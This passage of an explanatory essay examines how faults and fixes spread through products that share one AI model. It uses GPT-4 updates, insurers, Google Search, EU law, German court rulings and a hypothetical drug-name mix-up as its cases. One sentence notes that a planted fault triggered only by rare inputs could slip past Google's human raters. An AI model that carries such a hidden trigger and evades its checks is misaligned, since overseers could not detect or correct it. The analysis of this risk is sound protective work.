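Updates are more awkward because they are usually meant to help. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023 and checked whether its answers ran exactly as written. The share that ran fell from 52% to 10%, mainly, they found, because the June version surrounded its code with formatting marks. These marks make code easier to read and copy in a chat window, but they cause an error when a program passes the answer straight to a computer to run.

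A provider that looks mainly at average results can easily overlook an update's harm to one product. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% in a product that receives 80% of requests, but raises it from 5% to 15% in a product that receives the other 20%. The overall error rate falls from 9% to 7%, so the update looks like a success, even though the smaller product's error rate has tripled.

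The same thing can happen inside one company. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes an insurer that uses one model both to set prices and to estimate what open claims will eventually cost. If the insurer adopts a new version, both the prices and the estimates can shift at once. An update that makes the model better at extracting facts from claim files may also make personal characteristics easier to infer, which is a problem if the law forbids using them to set prices.

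Companies can protect themselves by comparing the old and new versions on their own data before they switch, but only if they know that something has changed. Blier-Wong points out that a provider can change how much computation a model uses for each answer without changing the version name that customers see. A company would then be relying on tests it ran before the service changed.

### How fixes spread

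The strongest argument for sharing a model is that repairs can spread as faults do. When a provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the corrected version benefits, as Blier-Wong notes, and the insurers also share the cost of developing the model. Separate models would each need their own repair, and some owners would probably never make it.

Companies that share a model can also afford more testing by splitting the cost. A $1 million safety test would be too expensive for many small companies, but split among 100 products it would cost $10,000 each. Wide use also reveals rare faults sooner. If a fault occurs once in a million requests, it will appear about once every 100 days in a product that handles 10,000 requests a day, but about once a day across 100 such products.

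A shared model causes bigger failures, so it has to be more reliable than separate models to make up for them. How much more depends on how harm grows with the number of products down at once. If harm is proportional to that number, any improvement in reliability makes sharing the better choice. If harm grows with the square of that number, the shared model would have to be down only 0.02% of the time, compared with 1% for the separate models, just to do no more harm than they do. More testing could plausibly achieve some of that improvement, but a shared model also has more uses to test. Bengio and colleagues observe that a model used across many sectors is very difficult to test fully before release, because its developer can't easily foresee everything that customers will do with it.

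Correcting a shared model can itself cause disruption. In one of Blier-Wong's examples, a provider corrects a model that had underestimated flood risk in a region. Several insurers then set aside more money or reduce their cover there at the same time. The new estimate is better, but homeowners who lose their cover may find that other insurers have just made the same decision.

Buying from several vendors may not help, because two vendors can build on the same base model. An insurer that switches vendors after finding a defect may get the same defect again. Blier-Wong therefore recommends a fallback that doesn't use the shared model, such as a simpler calculation based on the insurer's ordinary records. He supports these points with reasoning and has not measured the effects. He adds that the same error may affect insurers very differently if their customers and fine-tuning differ. To find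 out how much sharing matters, he proposes comparing insurers' errors when they use a shared model with their errors when they use separately trained ones.

Fixes can also spread less well than faults. A company that rents a model gets a correction as soon as the provider installs it, or when the company moves to the new version. A fine-tuned copy or distilled model inherits the original model's faults but isn't automatically corrected when the original is.

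Li and colleagues describe the same imbalance in the code that connects models to applications. Suppose a model's supplier publishes a software library that reports a low risk score whenever the model fails to answer. Applications that import the library can get a fix through a routine update. But if developers have copied an example with the same fault from the supplier's website into their own programs, the faulty code stays there even after the supplier corrects the example. Searching for identical code won't find every case, since the danger depends on what each application does with the score.

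Li and colleagues found that developers started work on 1,089 of the 1,359 weaknesses, but 198 of those could still be exploited afterwards in the way reported, even in a properly configured application. The study did not measure how fast fixes spread from shared code.

Nguyen and colleagues found that software built with different tools often relied on the same few functions to download and open models. If the maintainers of those functions made them refuse unsafe files by default, they could protect many projects without waiting for each developer to act. Those functions are also single points of failure, because a mistake in them would affect just as many projects.

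### How exposed search is

Google's ranking is better protected than most products that use a language model. Google owns and runs BERT itself, so no supplier can withdraw or change it without warning. If BERT stopped working, Google could still rank pages using its older signals, the kind of fallback that Blier-Wong recommends to insurers.

If a bad version of BERT misled DeepRank and RankEmbedBERT on many queries, Google's human raters would probably notice. A planted fault that appears only with a rare trigger would be harder to catch, because it might not affect any of the queries the raters see.

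The written answers are more exposed to a model failure than the links are. If the Gemini model behind AI Overviews went down, users would still have the links, but AI Mode has less to fall back on because the written answer is its main product. For both, a faulty model that keeps running is worse than one that stops, because a bad update could put false statements in front of a huge audience before anyone at Google noticed. This is probably the most serious single point of failure in Google Search, and the risk grows as Google merges its search products.

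Products can also share a search supplier. Other companies' assistants ground their answers in Google's results, so an outage or a bad ranking change at Google could affect products built on unrelated language models. A company that checks only its language models for single points of failure would miss this one.

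## Who must find and fix an inherited fault

The company that trains a shared model can change it, but doesn't see everything that customers do with it. Companies that build products on the model see their own products' answers, so they are the most likely to notice an inherited fault. But they often can't inspect or retrain the model, so they may be unable to repair the fault, and the company that trained the model may never hear about it.

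EU law gives the makers of large models some duties towards the companies that build on them, and German courts have begun to hold companies liable for their AI products' statements to the public. But no rule guarantees that anyone will look for a particular mistake. In practice, the product's maker has to test for it, and often only the model's maker can remove it.

### One fault in three products

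Suppose a base model learned in pretraining to confuse hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that doctors prescribe for itching, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. When someone asks what hydroxyzine is for, the model sometimes answers "high blood pressure".

When Gemini writes an AI Overview, Google controls both the model and the product. Google, an outside auditor or a reader could detect the mistake by comparing the overview with the pages it cites. The search team could work around it within hours by showing no overview for questions about either drug. The team could also correct the mistake in its own post-training, but the Gemini app would still have it until someone corrected that branch or the base model. Finding the cause inside the network would be hard even for Google, whose engineers built eDeepRank because they couldn't read BERT's ranking signals.

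Suppose another company has fine-tuned its own copy of an openly released model for a chat assistant. Its engineers have to correct their copy themselves, but first they have to learn of the mistake. When the assistant answers from memory, users have no cited page to check the answer against. A patient who takes hydroxyzine for itching would probably spot the error, but someone looking up a relative's tablets might not.

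The third product is an app that reminds people to take their medicine and answers questions about it. A small company built it on a model that it rents through an API. The developers can find the mix-up by testing, but can only work around it, for example by adding a warning to the prompt or looking the drug up in an official list. Only the supplier can correct the model. The supplier processes every question, but may have promised its customers not to read them. Even if the developers report the fault and the supplier fixes it, other customers may never learn that their products gave patients wrong answers.

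### What the EU requires of model makers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the main EU law on these models, imposes extra duties on makers of models that pose a "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model's maker through the companies that build on it.

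The drug mix-up clearly meets the last condition and could meet the second. It probably fails the first, because a weak model can confuse two drug names as easily as a powerful one. The legal definition of systemic risk therefore doesn't cover every fault that many products share.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters passes that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. BERT's training took far fewer operations, so the presumption doesn't apply to it, no matter how many products contain a copy. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, and the criteria include how many businesses use them.

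Every maker of a general-purpose model must document certain information and give it to authorities or downstream companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The information is meant to help those companies understand what the model can and can't do. A general warning about medical mistakes might satisfy the rule without mentioning hydroxyzine.

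Makers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's list of these risks includes biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that Google has signed the code of practice that guides companies on meeting these duties.

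The duties on model makers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. The high-risk rules in the table come from amendments that Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes.

| Rules | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
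| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model, order a maker to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

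Downstream companies have their own channel for complaints about model makers. The app's developers could use it if their supplier refused to give them the required documentation, but a wrong answer about a drug probably wouldn't be an infringement in itself.

### What the EU requires of search engines

The Digital Services Act, an EU law from 2022, covers the search service offered to users, whoever made the model. Its strictest rules apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing. The companies that run them must assess how their service could spread illegal content or harm public health, fundamental rights or elections. They must do this every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must also reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit every year.

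These duties fit a false overview about a medicine better than the AI Act's concept of systemic risk does, because public health is on their list and they apply whatever the source of the error. However, an annual assessment covers broad patterns and could easily miss an error about one pair of drug names. The rules don't apply to the small medication app.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a Digital Services Act investigation of X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, Help Net Security reports. For AI built into very large search engines, the AI Office now also enforces the AI Act's transparency rules and bans on harmful practices. National authorities enforce them for most other companies' products.

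### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German case that drew wide attention in June 2026 began with a mix-up much like the one between the two drugs. Google's AI Overviews had confused two related Munich publishers with other companies with bad reputations. The Munich Regional Court I granted the publishers an interim injunction on 28 May. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

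In January the publishers had searched for their company's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It then listed the signs of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. More than three weeks after the first complaint, Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and new ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

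Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone had told it about an obvious violation, and that readers could check the links. The court rejected both arguments. German law protects ordinary search results because nobody could use the web without them and a search company can't investigate every page it links to. But people can use the web without overviews, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Readers have no reason to check an answer that seems complete. The false connection didn't appear on any of the linked pages, so the publishers also couldn't have sued the owners of those pages for it.

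The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements. It refused Google the protection that the Digital Services Act gives to companies that only host other people's content. The new wording didn't end the case either, because Google couldn't rule out that its system would repeat the old claims.

Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), and no higher court appears to have ruled yet. Google says that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate and that they reflect what is on the web. That defence fits the case of the false football player, whose own posts supported the overview, better than this one.

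The judges did not need to know whether the mix-up came from Gemini's pretraining, the search team's post-training or the retrieved pages. That helps the victim, who could hardly find out. This approach is easy to apply to Google, which controls all three, but it leaves open what happens when one company runs the product and another makes the model.

### A clinic and its contractor

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on a case closer to that of the medication app. A cosmetic clinic had a chatbot on its website that a contractor had built. When someone asked whether the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot wrongly said they were and offered an appointment. According to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has posted, the clinic had never made that claim on its website.

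The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. The court still held the clinic liable, and responsible for its contractor's work. After the complaint, the clinic had added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist, which stopped the false answers. The judges took this as proof that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot. Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the clinic should have taken these steps before launch.

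An app developer in Germany therefore can't count on blaming the model's supplier. But the court applied unfair-competition law to misleading claims about the clinic's own doctors, and a false statement about a drug might raise different legal questions. The court did not decide whether a company is liable when a user provokes the error with a leading question, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a similar Canadian decision from 2024.

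In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno lists further rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees the German courts converging. A Berlin decision of 1 June (LG Berlin II, 2026) counts against this. A perfume company had complained about AI-generated search content on imitations of its scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected the company's trademark and competition claims because users understand such text as a summary of other websites. The Berlin and Munich cases involved different laws, so both rulings could be right. Still, the two courts disagree about what an ordinary reader thinks an overview is, and a higher court will probably have to settle that.

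### Why shared data is not enough

The 2025 US antitrust remedy addresses competition, not faulty answers. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its index and user data, including data used to train RankEmbed, but not the ranking models themselves. Competitors can train their own models on the data, which could make search engines less dependent on one another, but they can't use it to examine Google's model for faults or repair them.

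The new models might not be very independent either. Just as unrelated retrievers learned the same preference from MS MARCO, models that rivals train on Google's click data could reproduce the habits of Google's users.

### Testing the finished product

A test of the base model can't find faults that arise later, such as the preference that SimCSE picked up during fine-tuning. The clinic's chatbot gave its false answer even though the website's text was correct. Asking the finished chatbot one obvious question before launch might have exposed the problem.

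The rarer the error developers want to find, the more answers they must check. If 1 in 1,000 drug answers is wrong, the chance that 3,000 test answers are all right is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a developer who wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each would need 50 hours, and would have to start again after every important update.

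Random testing could still miss the mix-up. If one drug question in 50,000 concerns hydroxyzine, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 6% chance of including it. Testers would do better to start from pharmacists' lists of drug names that people confuse. They should also ask each question several times, because a generator that is right once may be wrong next time. Even so, they can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

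### Updates in stages

A supplier can release a new version to a small share of users first, compare the results, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. This should work well for common faults. GPT-4's share of directly usable code fell from 52% to 10% in 2023, so a trial with 20 programming problems would have produced about two usable answers instead of ten. The case for staged updates of shared models is based mostly on this kind of reasoning, since few people seem to have measured how much harm such updates prevent.

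Rare faults are harder to catch in a small trial. Suppose products built on a model receive a million drug questions a day, and an update makes 1 answer in 10,000 wrong. Releasing the update to everyone would cause 100 wrong answers a day, while releasing it to 1% of users would cause one. If users report only one error in 20, the supplier would receive about five reports a day after a full release, but one every 20 days from the trial. A week's trial would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one report.

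The supplier also has to keep the old version running, which takes up expensive hardware and delays improvements in the new one. Returning to an earlier version doesn't help if the model has confused the two drugs since pretraining, because every earlier version has the same fault.

### A second model, or no model

The medication app could ask another company's model to check each answer. This would catch some mix-ups but miss others, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes. It would also raise false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the second model flags 67 of them along with 5% of the correct ones. The developers would get 562 warnings, of which 495 would be mistaken. Someone would have to review them, or the app would have to withhold hundreds of correct answers. Running the second model on every answer could also roughly double the cost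 of each one.

For a fact such as what a drug is for, an official database is a better check. The app can recognise the drug's name in the question and show the approved text unchanged. That text won't have the model's mistake, because no model wrote it. The developers have to keep the database current, and it won't cover questions its compilers didn't foresee, such as whether a missed dose matters before a long flight.

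Simple filters are cheaper but cruder. Prompting has been an unreliable way to remove bias, so the clinic was probably wise not to rely on its prompt instruction alone. Its filter stopped the false claims, but it would also block a true answer about any qualified specialist who worked there.

Google could show only the links, but Techdirt points out that a chatbot company can't, because the generated answer is its whole service. If the medication app's database is down, the app should tell the user it can't answer instead of passing on the model's unchecked reply.

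### Disclosing the model

If companies disclosed which models their products use, someone who found the drug mix-up could warn the other companies affected. There is some evidence that such tracing works, since Nguyen and colleagues traced unsafe models to public code that specifies which model it loads. Nobody can do this for commercial products whose makers keep that information private.

The new European transparency rules only partly fill this gap. They require providers to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, but not which model the chatbot uses. Documentation about the model goes to authorities and downstream companies, so a patient or an outside researcher may never see it.

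A company can easily publish the name and version of the model it uses, although it may not want competitors to know its supplier and would have to update the notice whenever it switched models. The name alone can mislead, as with Siri and Gemini, so a useful notice would also state whether the company uses the model unchanged, has fine-tuned it or has distilled another model from it. Even then, the notice would only show which products to test for the fault.

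### Whether to require different models

Regulators could go further and require companies to spread their products over several models, but some products would then have to use a worse one. If the best model gets 2% of drug questions wrong and the next best gets 6% wrong, moving half the products from the first to the second would double the average error rate to 4%.

In return, fewer questions would get a wrong answer from every product. When all products share one model, 2% of questions do. With two models, the share falls to about 1% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the figure Gorbett and colleagues measured for different model families. Only people who compare answers would benefit, so the requirement doesn't seem worthwhile for a medication app.

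The trade-off would be more worthwhile if the two models were almost equally accurate, or if an outage of the shared model could stop an essential service. For drug information, a regulator could instead require companies to check answers against an official database, and let them choose the most accurate model.
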